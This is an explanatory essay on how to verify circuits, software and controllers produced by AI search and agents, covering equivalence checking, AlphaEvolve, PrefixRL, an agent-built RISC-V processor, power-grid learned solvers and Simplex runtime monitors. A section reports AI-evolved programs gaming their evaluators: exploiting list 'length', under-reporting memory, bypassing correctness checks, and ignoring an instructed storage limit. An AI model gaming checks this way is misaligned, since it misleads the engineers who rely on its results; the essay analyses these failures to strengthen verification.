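An 8-bit adder has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and engineers can easily test them all. A 64-bit adder has 2^128 pairs, and testing them all would take about 10^22 years at a billion tests a second.

Engineers instead compare the new adder with one they already trust. They join the two into a single circuit called a miter:

1. Both adders receive the same inputs.
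2. For each pair of matching output bits, a gate outputs 1 if the two bits differ.
3. A final gate outputs 1 if any of those gates does.

A solver then searches for an input that makes the final gate output 1. Any such input is a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, the two adders are equivalent. Some solvers also log a proof that a separate checker can verify.

Take a single column of an addition, with bits a and b and a carry c from the column to its right. The column should pass on a carry if at least two of the three are 1. Here are two ways to compute that:

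old carry = (a AND b) OR (c AND (a OR b))

new carry = (a AND b) OR (c AND (a XOR b))

XOR gives 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1. The circuits differ internally when a and b are both 1, because OR then gives 1 and XOR gives 0. But in that case a AND b is 1, so both circuits still pass on a carry. No input makes the final results differ, so the solver reports that the circuits are equivalent. If the new circuit lacked the (a AND b) part, the solver would have returned a counterexample such as a = 1, b = 1, c = 0.

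### Why adders are easy and multipliers are hard

In an adder, the columns to the right of any given column affect it only through a single carry bit. Drechsler (2020), in *PolyAdd*, used this to show that adders are easy to verify with binary decision diagrams, which are diagrams of yes-or-no questions with repeated parts merged, and can also store the ACAS Xu table. If the questions go through the columns from right to left, the diagram for the top bit of a 64-bit sum needs at most 196 questions. For a fixed order of questions, each function has only one such diagram, so two circuits are equivalent exactly when their diagrams match. Drechsler proved for three types of adder that the work of building the diagrams grows only as a fixed power of the number of bits, whereas exhaustive testing takes four times as long with each bit added to both numbers.

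A 64-bit multiplier multiplies every bit of one number by every bit of the other, then adds the resulting 4,096 one-bit products in columns. The middle columns contain dozens of products as well as carries from neighboring columns, so one bit is not enough to summarize the columns to their right. Drechsler notes that decision diagrams perform poorly on multipliers.

How hard it is to prove two circuits equivalent depends largely on how similar they are. *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (2026) describes short proofs that a multiplier gives the same result for x times y as for y times x. The proofs work through narrow strips of neighboring columns. But design tools often rearrange a multiplier to make it smaller or faster. In *ReVEAL*, Chen, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) explain that this hides the standard building blocks that verification tools look for. The formulas in algebraic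 proofs can then become too large to handle.

In one benchmark from *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026), solvers compare pairs of multipliers, commonly for 16-bit numbers. The baseline solver finished none of the four validation cases. Engineers could instead test every pair of 16-bit inputs, but this is impractical for 32-bit numbers.

Chen and colleagues check optimized multipliers with the help of a neural network, which predicts the standard architecture each one came from. Their program then picks a verified multiplier with that architecture, and a solver compares the two. A wrong prediction may leave the solver unable to finish, but it cannot make a faulty multiplier pass. The method was about 13 times as fast as earlier tools that combine solvers with algebra. *Miter-Aware LUT Mapping* (2026) also reports faster checking after rewriting the miter so that its two halves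 look more alike.

These methods depend on the new circuit resembling a known one. If a search produced an entirely new kind of multiplier, engineers might have nothing similar to compare it with. Anyone planning such a search should therefore first decide how to check the result, as the CryptOpt team did.

### Nvidia's adders

A simple adder is slow because a carry may have to pass through all 64 columns one at a time. Faster adders work on blocks of neighboring columns. For each block, they compute whether it generates a carry by itself and whether it would pass on a carry from the right. Two neighboring blocks, an upper one on the left and a lower one on the right, combine like this:

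generates = upper generates OR (upper passes on AND lower generates)

passes on = upper passes on AND lower passes on

Designers can group the blocks in any way without changing the sum, much as (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c). The grouping affects the circuit's size and speed. A complete plan for combining the blocks is called a prefix graph.

*PrefixRL* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network trained at Nvidia by reinforcement learning to find good plans. A plan for a 32-bit adder can include or omit a combining step at each of 465 places, which gives 2^465 possible plans, a 140-digit number, although not all are valid. Each run started from one of two textbook adders, and each move added or removed one step. A program then added any other steps the plan needed to be valid, turned the plan into gates, optimized the gates with a standard design tool, and measured the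 area and delay. The 64-bit search took 500,000 moves over about five days.

Roy and colleagues also tried scoring plans with a quick formula instead of the design tool. The resulting adders scored better on the formula than all the earlier designs, but once the design tool had turned them into optimized circuits, a textbook adder from 1960 could be both smaller and faster. The search had optimized for the formula, which left out effects that matter in a physical circuit.

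With the design tool in the loop, the search saved up to 16.0% of the area for 32-bit adders and up to 30.2% for 64-bit adders, compared with earlier designs of the same speed. At most speeds, though, the 32-bit adders saved only 2% to 8%. NVIDIA's *Designing Arithmetic Circuits with Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports a 64-bit adder that took up 25% less area than one from a leading commercial tool at the same speed.

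Nvidia also says that its Hopper graphics processors contain nearly 13,000 instances of AI-designed circuits. Many of these may be copies of a few designs, and the company does not say how much area they save on the whole chip.

According to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, calls the circuits "bizarre". In Communications of the ACM's *AI Reinvents Chip Design*, Shawn Blanton of Carnegie Mellon University warns that designers who lack a grounding in AI may use it as a black box, unable to judge whether its solutions are right. This worry is reasonable in general, but an equivalence check can show whether an adder is correct, however strange it looks.

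PrefixRL also avoids most of the problem by restricting the search. Since the program repairs every plan before scoring it, each candidate should add correctly. A bug in the repair program or in the step that generates the gates could still produce a wrong circuit. Neither Roy and colleagues' paper nor Nvidia's post describes an equivalence check on the finished adders. Nvidia probably ran one, because chipmakers routinely compare a circuit's gates with its original description.

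Such a check should be practical for any adder that PrefixRL produces. Drechsler's limits on the size of the diagrams apply to the "generates" and "passes on" bits of a block however the adder divides it, so an irregular design should be about as easy to verify as a textbook one.

### Google's TPU circuits

Google used AlphaEvolve, its language-model search system, to look for ways to reduce the area and power use of an arithmetic circuit in its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the chips it designs for AI. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers had already optimized the circuit heavily, but the system found a simple rewrite that removed some unnecessary bits. TPU designers confirmed that the change was correct, and Google included it in an upcoming chip. Synthesis tools used later in the design process independently found the same improvement, so the finished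 chip probably gained little.

Some unnecessary bits never affect the output, and a circuit without them would pass an ordinary equivalence check. Others affect it only for inputs that the rest of the chip never sends. To prove that removing those is safe, engineers must assume a limit on the inputs, and the proof no longer applies if someone reuses the circuit where that limit does not hold. Novikov and colleagues do not explain which kind AlphaEvolve removed.

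Google DeepMind's May 2026 progress report, *AlphaEvolve*, describes a more ambitious result. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, says AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of TPUs.

Google has published little about how it checked either circuit. Novikov and colleagues write that the final version of the first circuit had to pass "robust verification methods", but they do not name them. Google has not said what the second circuit does, how much it saves or how it was verified. The company very likely did verify it, given the cost of a mistake. But a buyer who wanted to use such a chip in a critical system would also need the reference circuit, any limits on the inputs, and a proof that an independent checker can confirm.

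Google has also used a reinforcement learning method called AlphaChip to arrange components on its TPUs. The dispute over how well AlphaChip performs has little bearing on safety, because placement changes a circuit's timing and power use but not its intended logic. A bad layout can still cause errors if signals arrive too late, so engineers need to run a timing analysis and check that the layout matches the circuit, as they do for layouts drawn by people.

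### A processor from 219 words

An adder can be checked against an obvious reference, but a new processor usually has no older circuit that should behave identically at every moment. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes how Verkor's AI agent designed a processor in 12 hours from a 219-word list of requirements. The processor runs a basic version of RISC-V, an open standard that defines the instructions a processor accepts and what each one does. In simulation, it ran at 1.48 gigahertz and performed about as well as a low-end Intel laptop chip from 2011.

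The 219-word figure is a little misleading, because the agent also had the RISC-V manual and Spike, a program that simulates a RISC-V processor. These specify what every instruction should do. The 219 words covered the rest, including the connections to memory and a target for the average number of clock cycles per instruction. Without that target, the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor.

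The agent first tested each module separately. It then ran test programs on the simulated processor and on Spike, and compared every change to the registers and memory. In one test, the third value written to a register was wrong. The processor had started the next instruction before finishing a jump, as modern processors do, but then failed to discard that instruction. The agent traced the fault and repaired it.

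That bug was easy to find because jumps are common. A bug that appears only for a rare sequence of instructions, or for particular numbers, could go undetected by every test program. One of the test programs, CoreMark, was also the benchmark the agent had to optimize for. Passing a test that guided the search is weak evidence of correctness, as explained earlier.

The 219-word requirements also fell far short of those for a safety-critical processor. They did not cover interrupts, error detection or what to do after a hardware fault, so a processor could meet all of them and still be unsuitable for an aircraft.

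Nobody had manufactured the processor when Verkor announced it. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec* notes that the processor's layout uses an academic design kit, not a real production process. TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* reports that Verkor planned to show a version running on a reprogrammable chip.

Two months later, Verkor presented four larger or more specialized designs from an improved agent:

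| Design | Main tests |
|---|---|
| Adder for 32-bit floating-point numbers | 918,000 test cases, compared with a standard Python library |
| Encryption circuit | Official test cases and about 100,000 random ones |
| Network switch that also adds up data | About 23,000 simulated packets |
| Accelerator for language models | Tests of each module, and a simulated run of a small model on short inputs |

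The 918,000 cases covered about one in 20 trillion of the 2^64 possible combinations of two 32-bit inputs. The rounding rules define a single correct answer for each sum, so this adder is well suited to formal verification, but Krishna and colleagues describe only tests. Testing did catch a serious mistake in the accelerator, where a formula for computing exponentials was too inaccurate for some inputs.

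In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a person set the goals and approved the work while AI agents extended a simple processor. The agents could test their designs on a real reprogrammable chip, and their recorded activity includes 115 simulations and four runs on the chip. Hardware runs can reveal faults that a simulator misses, but they test the processor only on the programs that someone chooses to run.

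### What passing the checks is worth

Human design teams have trouble with verification too. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) estimates that verification takes 60% to 70% of a chip's development cost and schedule. At their peak, chip projects have on average more than 14 verification engineers and about 12 designers, and the designers spend half their time on verification. Defects still get through, and some force the company to change the design and manufacture the chip again.

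The survey, published in October 2026, found that language models are most useful when simulators and solvers check their work. But it concluded that a design these tools accept may still be incorrect. For example, a language model may write a property that the tool can prove but that misstates what the designers wanted.

In *CKTFORMALIZER*, Xiong, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how much different checks reveal by having a language model write circuits in a language built on the proof system Lean. The language's compiler rejects some common mistakes, such as connecting an 8-bit signal to a 16-bit one. Between 91% and 99% of the designs compiled, depending on the benchmark, but only 40.5% to 83.3% passed simulation. One failure was a memory block that gave the wrong signal when it was full. The same model did better on all four benchmarks when it wrote ordinary circuit code, so the stricter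 language did not make designs more likely to behave correctly.

Passing simulation was not always enough either. On the hardest benchmark, only 31% of the designs that passed also passed a second simulation, run on the gates that design tools had produced from them. On another benchmark, every design that passed the first simulation also passed the second. The gap is large enough to matter, though some of the failures may reflect the test setup rather than the circuits.

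Xiong and colleagues also had the model prove that circuits matched their specifications. On 30 problems, it completed 16 proofs in a single attempt and 19 when it could see what remained to be proved after each step. These results have two weaknesses as safety evidence. The proofs cover only the circuit as written in Lean, so the ordinary circuit code that the compiler generates from it must be checked separately. The model also wrote both the specifications and the circuits, so the same misunderstanding could appear in each.

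### Sorting simple devices from complex ones

A useful way to sort these designs is by whether tests and analysis together can cover everything a device might do. The NRC's complete-testing rule for reactor equipment makes a similar distinction.

An adder from PrefixRL is a simple device. It has no memory of earlier sums, an equivalence check covers all its inputs, and a timing analysis can show whether the answer arrives in time, so its origin hardly matters, as with the vote-counting circuit. But a graphics processor containing thousands of adders proved correct is still a complex device, and the proofs provide no evidence about the rest of it.

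Verkor's processor is too complex to test completely. Its 31 general-purpose registers alone hold 992 bits, and its behavior also depends on memory and on several partly finished instructions. A regulator would therefore normally look for evidence of a disciplined design process.

The agent can produce process evidence itself. It wrote a design proposal, kept it up to date and had a copy of itself review the multiplier. The copy worked through seven scenarios, raised two major concerns and approved the design. Such documents may help engineers find mistakes, but a regulator should give them little weight. Process evidence is persuasive partly because a careful review takes effort and judgment from someone independent of the designer. An agent can produce a convincing report in minutes without that effort or judgment.

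Proving the processor correct would be better. Xiong and colleagues note that companies have used the theorem prover ACL2 to verify hardware, and the RISC-V manual could be the basis for a specification. Until someone completes such a proof, an agent-built processor should not control anything dangerous unless an independent system can take over. As with reactor backups, the same agent should not build that system.

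This restriction has almost no downside for now, because established processors are much faster than Verkor's. That could change soon, since Verkor says the agent it introduced in May 2026 could handle tasks 80 times as large as those handled by the agent that had built the processor five months earlier.

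## Evolved scheduling rules and software in Google's data centers

Unlike a chipmaker, a data-center operator can restore the old version if a new design is faulty. Google runs several pieces of software that AlphaEvolve discovered, including a short rule that helps decide which machine runs each job. Google accepted this rule based on simulations and measurements, without a proof. That was reasonable because a bad rule would waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine that can't run it.

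### How AlphaEvolve searches

Engineers mark the parts of a program that AlphaEvolve may change and write an evaluator that gives any version one or more scores. Novikov and colleagues describe the loop that follows:

1. AlphaEvolve picks earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt, along with their scores.
2. A language model proposes edits, each consisting of a passage to find and the text to replace it with.
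3. The evaluator runs the edited program. Easy tests can come first, so that poor candidates drop out cheaply.
4. The new program and its scores go into the database.

The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the highest scorers, so that the search does not converge too early on one idea. In 2025 the system used two of Google's Gemini models, a fast one for many suggestions and a stronger one for fewer but better ones. It needed thousands of suggestions, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions, so engineers can use around 100 hours of computing time to evaluate each candidate.

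### The Borg rule

Google's Borg system assigns jobs to machines in its data centers. If a machine runs out of memory while much of its processor is idle, no more jobs fit, and the idle capacity, which Google calls "stranded," is wasted.

An early version of AlphaEvolve found a rule for reducing this waste, starting from the one Google already used. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job needs, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

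−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Borg gives the job to the machine with the highest score, though it also takes other objectives into account. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a job needs 1 processor core and 4 gigabytes of memory:

| Machine | Free capacity | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 cores, 8 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3 |
| B | 10 cores, 10 GB | 0.1 | 0.4 | −(0.1 + 0.4 + 4 + 0.25) = −4.75 |

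Machine A scores higher. Two such jobs would fill it exactly, whereas two on machine B would leave 8 cores and only 2 gigabytes of memory, too little for a third. A lopsided fit lowers the score because m/c + c/m is smallest when c and m are equal. The c + m part gives the emptier of two equally balanced machines a higher score.

During the search, a simulator scored each candidate on past records of Google's workloads and machines. Novikov and colleagues then tested the best candidate on recent data that the search had not used. It beat the existing rule, and Google installed it across its whole fleet. Later measurements matched the simulator's results and showed that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. By May 2025 the rule had been in use for over a year, according to Novikov and colleagues.

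This sequence of tests is sensible. Outsiders can check the formula, but they cannot check the size of the gain because the account of the tests omits the simulation scores, the size of the test set and the method behind the 0.7% figure.

### Why a poor ranking is tolerable

Borg first finds the available machines that can run the job, and the evolved rule only ranks those. Even a rule that always picked the worst of them would produce a valid assignment. Novikov and colleagues therefore call the resulting decisions "effectively correct by construction".

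This argument has two limits. First, the formula divides by zero if a job needs no memory or no processor capacity, which could crash the rule before it produces a ranking. Borg's jobs presumably always request some of each, or other code handles the exception. Second, stranded capacity can become a safety problem if a data center is nearly full and an important service has to wait for a machine. Because the whole fleet uses the same rule, an unusual mix of jobs could cause problems in many places at once, a form of common-cause failure. An operator could guard against this by keeping the old rule ready and switching back automatically if stranded capacity rises above a set threshold.

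Google applied a similar restriction when it used AlphaEvolve to speed up part of training its Gemini models. Training involves multiplying large matrices, which the software divides into tiles. AlphaEvolve could change only the rule for choosing the tile size, so a poor choice would slow the calculation without changing what it computes. The evolved rule made this step 23% faster on average and cut total training time by 1%. Novikov and colleagues ran the search on half of the matrix sizes they collected from users and kept the other half for testing.

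### Readable code instead of a neural network

Google could have used deep reinforcement learning to produce a neural network for Borg. Novikov and colleagues chose AlphaEvolve's code because it performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. They do not give figures for the comparison. With the code, an engineer can see why Borg chose machine A by working out both scores by hand, and a reviewer can quickly spot the possible division by zero.

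Although the code was readable, the 0.7% gain still had to be measured because nobody could deduce it from the formula. That formula was short, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that AlphaEvolve's programs are often thousands of lines long, and that mathematicians who use it tend to judge the programs by their results instead of reading them.

### Compiler output and database storage

AlphaEvolve has also edited code where a mistake would produce wrong answers. Novikov and colleagues had it rewrite the output of XLA, a compiler for machine-learning programs. This code calculates attention, the central operation in most language models, for one widely used model. AlphaEvolve made the main part 32% faster and the steps before and after it 15% faster.

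The evaluator compared every edited version with the original on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. This mattered because random tests can miss rare errors, as with the encryption code described earlier. Novikov and colleagues do not explain how the experts confirmed this or say whether Google used the code. A machine-checked proof would be better evidence, especially because the compiler's output was in a format meant for debugging, not for people to edit.

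In May 2026 Novikov and colleagues reported a change to Spanner, Google's large-scale database. Spanner saves new data in batches and later merges them, which means writing some of the data again. AlphaEvolve improved the rules for this merging and reduced the ratio of data written to data submitted by 20%. If Spanner had been writing 10 bytes for every byte submitted, it would now write 8.

A rule that only decides when and what to merge should not corrupt data, provided the merging code works. But if the rule postpones merges, reading will usually be slower and the data will usually take up more space. The announcement gives no figures for either effect and does not describe any tests.

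| Change | Published evidence |
|---|---|
| Borg rule | The formula, a description of the simulation and tests, and a measured gain after installation |
| Tile sizes | A measured speedup on real chips, with half the matrix sizes kept for testing |
| Compiler output | A measured speedup, random tests and a statement that experts confirmed the code |
| Spanner | The 20% reduction |

As with the TPU circuits, Google presumably has much more evidence than it has published.

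### How searches exploit weak evaluators

The 11 mathematicians in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments, and programs often got high scores by exploiting the evaluator. One program created a new type of list and changed what its "length" meant. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluator, but the evaluator has to process whatever a program passes to it. An AI critic that looked for known loopholes before each run helped but did not solve the problem.

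In *ArchAgent*, Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design rules for a processor's cache, a small, fast memory that has to discard old data to make room for new. One evolved rule seemed to beat the best existing design by 3% to 4%, but it exploited a subtler loophole by not storing some of the data the processor wrote. The simulator did not support this, so it lost the data and did not count the time needed to save it.

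The simulator contained a check for this mistake, but compilers can leave out such checks when optimization is on. Gupta and colleagues needed optimization because a single simulation could take more than 12 hours. The size of the gain was not an obvious warning either, since new designs in this field typically gain 1% to 3%. On the same programs, the best valid rule they eventually found gained only 0.9%.

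In *VULCAN*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2027) found false accounting in rules that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 evolved for a different kind of cache. Each rule had to report the memory it used for its own notes on each stored object. Some reported 16 bytes but used up to 40, so the simulator let them store more objects than would fit, about 21% too many if each object were 100 bytes. The appendix says that all fifty evolved rules under-reported their memory use, but the main text says only that "several" did, including the best one. After the researchers corrected the accounting, the best rule still performed about as well as several human designs.

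A more capable coding agent then wrote ten rules. None used the same loophole, but four changed internal counters that they were only supposed to read. Another could free the same memory twice, which can crash a program or corrupt its data. The tests missed this bug because they never called the function that contained it.

### Sakana AI's kernels

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that evolved kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), the company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over the usual versions, but an outside user then examined some of the kernels and found a flaw in the tests. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company admitted that a memory exploit had let its system avoid the correctness check in a number of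 cases. It apologized and promised to revise its results.

*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes another trick, in which a kernel that does nothing passes because the test reads memory that still holds an earlier result. Testers can prevent this by filling that memory with meaningless values before each run.

Sakana AI's researchers later measured how much flawed test problems could inflate results. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer system on 200 standard tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times after they removed the flawed tasks.

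One kernel appeared to be 124 times as fast as the original. Its task included a step that turns a list of numbers into shares adding up to 1, but each list contained only one number, so the share was always 1 and the kernel used that value without calculating it. This was correct for the task but would be wrong for any longer list. Proving that the kernel matched the original on that task would not have exposed the problem, because the task was a poor example of real use.

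Lange and colleagues also had language models review kernels before testing. The models were 73% to 82% accurate, depending on the type of error, which is good enough to save testing time but not to replace the tests.

### What coding agents actually change

Much of what these evolutionary searches do is fairly easy to understand. Pelleriti and colleagues sorted the edits in their 121 runs into nine types, and the most common was adjusting numbers in the program. Changes to the program's basic structure were rarer but more likely to raise the score.

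They also took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and had a conventional optimizer tune the numbers, using 24 trials per program. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program did at least as well as the best program from the full run. If this holds for infrastructure software, engineers could often stop a search early, choose a structure they understand and tune only its numbers. The Borg formula is an exception because it contains no tuned numbers.

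Pelleriti and colleagues then repeated the prompts behind 36 breakthroughs. They almost never got the same program, but the new programs typically achieved about three-quarters of the original score. An operator who dislikes an obscure program may therefore be able to get a clearer one by rerunning the search, perhaps with some loss of performance.

### Limiting what the search can write

Asking a model to follow the rules is a weak restriction. Gupta and colleagues told their models to treat a 48-kilobyte storage limit as strict and to obey it honestly. The models still occasionally ignored instructions, so people had to check the final designs by hand.

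A restricted interface makes some violations impossible, but it can also remove the benefit of searching. Dwivedula and colleagues first had a standard cache rule pick eight objects and an evolved rule choose which of them to discard. None of the evolved rules had safety bugs, but the best one hardly improved on the standard rule.

Their Vulcan system allows more freedom. The language model writes a function that either scores each option or calculates a single number, and trusted code handles the memory, the records of past events and the resulting action. The function must be written in Anvil, a small language without direct memory access or unlimited loops. The function therefore can't corrupt memory and always finishes, as long as the trusted code it calls is sound.

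In one test, Vulcan evolved a rule for running jobs on cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at any time. The rule saved 1.7 times as much money as the one found by an unrestricted search with the same budget. The final test covered 21,600 cases, and the search had used only 5% of them.

The Borg rule has much the same form as Vulcan's scoring functions. An interface like this can prevent the memory bug and the altered counters even on paths that no test covers. But it can't show that a ranking is good, since a rule that always discards the most useful object would also be valid Anvil code. To judge the ranking, engineers need an evaluator with realistic workloads and test data that the search has never used.

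For data centers that support critical services, a reasonable policy would allow an evolved ranking to be adopted on the basis of measured performance if trusted code has already excluded every unsafe choice. The operator should install it in part of the fleet first, compare it with the old scheduling rule and be able to switch back quickly. Edits to compiler output have no such protection, so they should be proved equivalent to the original code before a critical service relies on them.

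## Learned controllers for power grids and cooling plants

A bad scheduling rule in a data center wastes computing capacity, but bad settings in a power grid can overload a line and cause a blackout. Researchers have nevertheless trained neural networks to choose settings for power plants, and Google has used neural networks to control the cooling in several of its data centers. Nobody has proved that these networks always produce safe settings, so safety depends on how engineers check each output and on what takes over when a neural network fails.

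### Optimal power flow

Grid operators have to decide how much power each generator should produce. Optimal power flow is the problem of finding the cheapest choice that keeps the grid within its limits. Jin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LUMINA*, give the standard form. A generator that produces power P costs

a·P² + b·P + c

where a, b and c are fixed numbers for that generator. The aim is to make the total for all generators as small as possible, subject to four conditions:

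- At every junction, the power flowing in equals the power flowing out.
- Every generator stays between its minimum and maximum output.
- Voltages stay within their limits.
- No line carries more power than its rating allows.

Suppose a city needs 150 megawatts. Power costs $20 per megawatt-hour from a distant plant and $50 from a plant in the city, and the line from the distant plant can carry 100 megawatts. Ignoring losses, the cheapest solution that doesn't overload the line takes 100 megawatts from the distant plant and 50 from the local one, at $4,500 an hour. A neural network trained on past solutions might output 103 and 47 instead, which would cost $4,410 an hour but overload the line by 3%.

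A low cost is no evidence that an answer is safe. In *ML-OPF-Bench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), a simple statistical model came within an average of 0.003% of the best cost on a 300-junction grid but still broke the grid's limits.

Real grids use alternating current, which makes the power flow equations much harder to solve. Operators usually solve a simplified version called DC optimal power flow, which ignores energy losses, voltage changes, and reactive power (power that swings back and forth without doing useful work but affects the voltage). *Quantifying the Cost of Restoring AC Feasibility for Approximate Optimal Power Flow* (Johnson and Shin, 2026) explains that a real grid can never use these solutions exactly as computed, so operators adjust them until they satisfy the full equations.

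Johnson and Shin also estimated the smallest adjustment that would work. On average, it changed the output of generators that make up 15.6% of total capacity, and the result cost 1.10% more than solving the full problem directly. Conventional practice thus already starts from an answer that breaks the rules and repairs it, so using a neural network whose answers sometimes need repair is a smaller change than it may seem.

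### What AlphaEvolve improved

Google trained a graph neural network, which follows the connections in the grid, to solve the full alternating-current problem. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve raised the share of problems for which the network found a feasible solution, one that meets all the conditions, from 14% to over 88%. They say this greatly reduces the need for heavy processing afterward.

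The announcement omits the size of the test grids, what AlphaEvolve changed and how far the remaining answers exceeded the limits. The size of the violations matters because a line 0.1% over its rating is a much less serious problem than one 50% over.

Kohli and Vahdat say in *Find out how AlphaEvolve has gone from research to solving real-life problems* that AlphaEvolve showed the potential to stabilize power grids "in simulations". Google has not named any grid operator that uses the system.

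An operator that used such a network every five minutes would need 288 answers a day. About 248 of them would be infeasible at the old success rate, and up to 35 at the new one. Sending even one infeasible answer straight to the generators could be dangerous, but if a program checks every answer first, an infeasible one mainly causes a delay.

Checking proposed generator settings is much easier than finding the best ones. A standard calculation gives the resulting voltages and line flows, and a program compares these with the limits. In the example above, it would find 103 megawatts on a line rated for 100. A repair program could then move 3 megawatts from the distant plant to the local one, which adds $90 an hour to the cost and gives the best solution. CompCert's register allocator relies on a similar check.

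### How well repair works

*Improving Learned AC-OPF Feasibility under Distribution Shift with PF-in-the-Loop Correction* (Afrin and Ardakanian, 2026) tested this approach on three learned methods and a small grid with 14 junctions. Under ordinary loads, nearly all the answers were feasible. In a simulation of extreme weather, two of the methods never gave a feasible answer in 1,000 attempts.

Their repair program calculates how far an answer exceeds the limits, finds changes to the settings that would reduce the excess, makes them and checks again, up to 40 times. It fixed every infeasible answer in all the test conditions. The learned methods took 70 milliseconds or less on average, including the check and any repair, compared with 220 for a conventional solver.

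Repair was less successful on larger grids. Liu and colleagues tested a method that checks the network's answer and passes it to a conventional optimizer if it fails. On the 300-junction grid, all 1,000 answers failed the check, and the optimizer could not repair 108 of them. The whole process took about 1.6 seconds per case, compared with 0.02 seconds for the network alone, so most of the speed advantage disappeared.

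Afrin and Ardakanian acknowledge that their program is not guaranteed to find a feasible answer. *UNION* (2026) describes another learned system whose repair step stops after a fixed number of attempts. An operator therefore needs a rule for when no feasible answer is found, such as running a conventional solver or returning to its usual procedure. The operator should never send out the least bad answer just because time has run out.

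Failures are also likely to cluster. When Liu and colleagues moved the networks from typical conditions to heavy load and different limits on a grid with 118 junctions, the top-ranked method's average error rose from 0.3% to 87%. Only the methods that finished with a calculation using the new limits kept violations low. A network that is right 88% of the time in testing could be wrong almost every time during a heat wave, when operators have the least spare capacity. They should test the fallback under those conditions and be prepared to run without the network for days.

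The check can also miss overloads that would occur if a line failed. Afrin and Ardakanian's check covers only the grid as it stands. Suppose two lines share a flow of 160 megawatts equally, and each can carry 100. The grid passes the check, but if one line fails, the other has to carry all 160. Operators plan for such losses, so the check should be repeated with each important line and generator removed.

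Conventional solvers are also getting faster. Johnson and Shin cite a grid with 78,484 junctions for which a graphics processor solved the full problem in about 16 seconds, while an ordinary processor took about 390. This weakens the case for using a neural network to run the grid every five minutes. The case is stronger for planning studies, because Jin and colleagues say these can involve millions of scenarios, and because engineers can check the important results before anyone acts on them.

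### Google's data-center cooling

In 2016 Google began using neural networks to recommend settings for the cooling equipment in its data centers. Operators learned from the recommendations, for example, that spreading the work over more machines saves energy, but they found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the next version, which controls the equipment directly.

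Every five minutes, the system collects readings from thousands of sensors. Its networks predict how different actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system then picks the action with the lowest predicted energy use among those that meet its safety limits, and sends it to the data center.

When the system took control, each unit of cooling required 12% less energy than it had historically, and after nine months it required about 30% less. These figures cover only cooling, not the data centers' total electricity use. Because the baseline is past performance, other changes at the sites may explain part of the saving.

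Operators set limits on Google's learned cooling controller, and Google restricted it to a narrower range of settings than the equipment allows, giving up some possible savings. The controller checks each action against the operators' limits before sending it, and the data center's control system then checks the action against its own limits. The local check is more valuable because it still works if the cloud software is faulty.

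The system also discards actions when it has low confidence in its predictions. This is weaker protection, since a network can make wrong predictions with high confidence in conditions missing from its training data.

Operators can switch off AI control at any time, and the ordinary on-site rules then take over. If the AI breaks a safety limit, the system automatically moves to a neutral state. Both handovers are gradual, to prevent sudden changes in the equipment.

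These arrangements suit a controller that keeps learning, because the local limits and ordinary rules stayed outside the learning process while the training data grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million in under a year. However, Gamble and Gao do not report how often the checks blocked an action or the operators took over, which a regulator would want to know.

### The Simplex architecture

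Google's handover resembles the Simplex architecture, which combines a high-performance controller with a simple one that engineers trust. A runtime monitor switches between them. *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, by Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues, explains how to choose when to switch.

The monitor has to switch to the trusted controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. The states where it can do so form the recoverable region. Kouskoulas and colleagues divide this region into "safeable" states, where the monitor can safely wait until its next check to switch, and "critical" states, where it has to switch immediately.

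Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cooling water in a data center must not exceed 30°C. Whatever the learned controller does, the water warms by at most 0.5°C a minute. The backup chillers take four minutes to start, after which the water cools. The monitor checks the temperature once a minute.

The water can warm by 4 × 0.5 = 2°C while the backup starts, so the recoverable region ends at 28°C. It could warm another 0.5°C before the next check, so the learned controller may operate only up to 27.5°C.

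| Water temperature | State | Monitor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 27.5°C | Safeable | Leave the learned controller in charge |
| Above 27.5°C, up to 28°C | Critical | Switch now; the water will stay within the limit |
| Above 28°C, up to 30°C | Unsafe | Switch now, but the water may exceed the limit |
| Above 30°C | Failed | Keep the backup running and protect the servers |

The monitor only needs a limit on how much harm the learned controller could do before the next check, regardless of how the controller works. Engineers can retrain or replace the controller without redoing the calculation, as long as the water still cannot warm faster than 0.5°C a minute.

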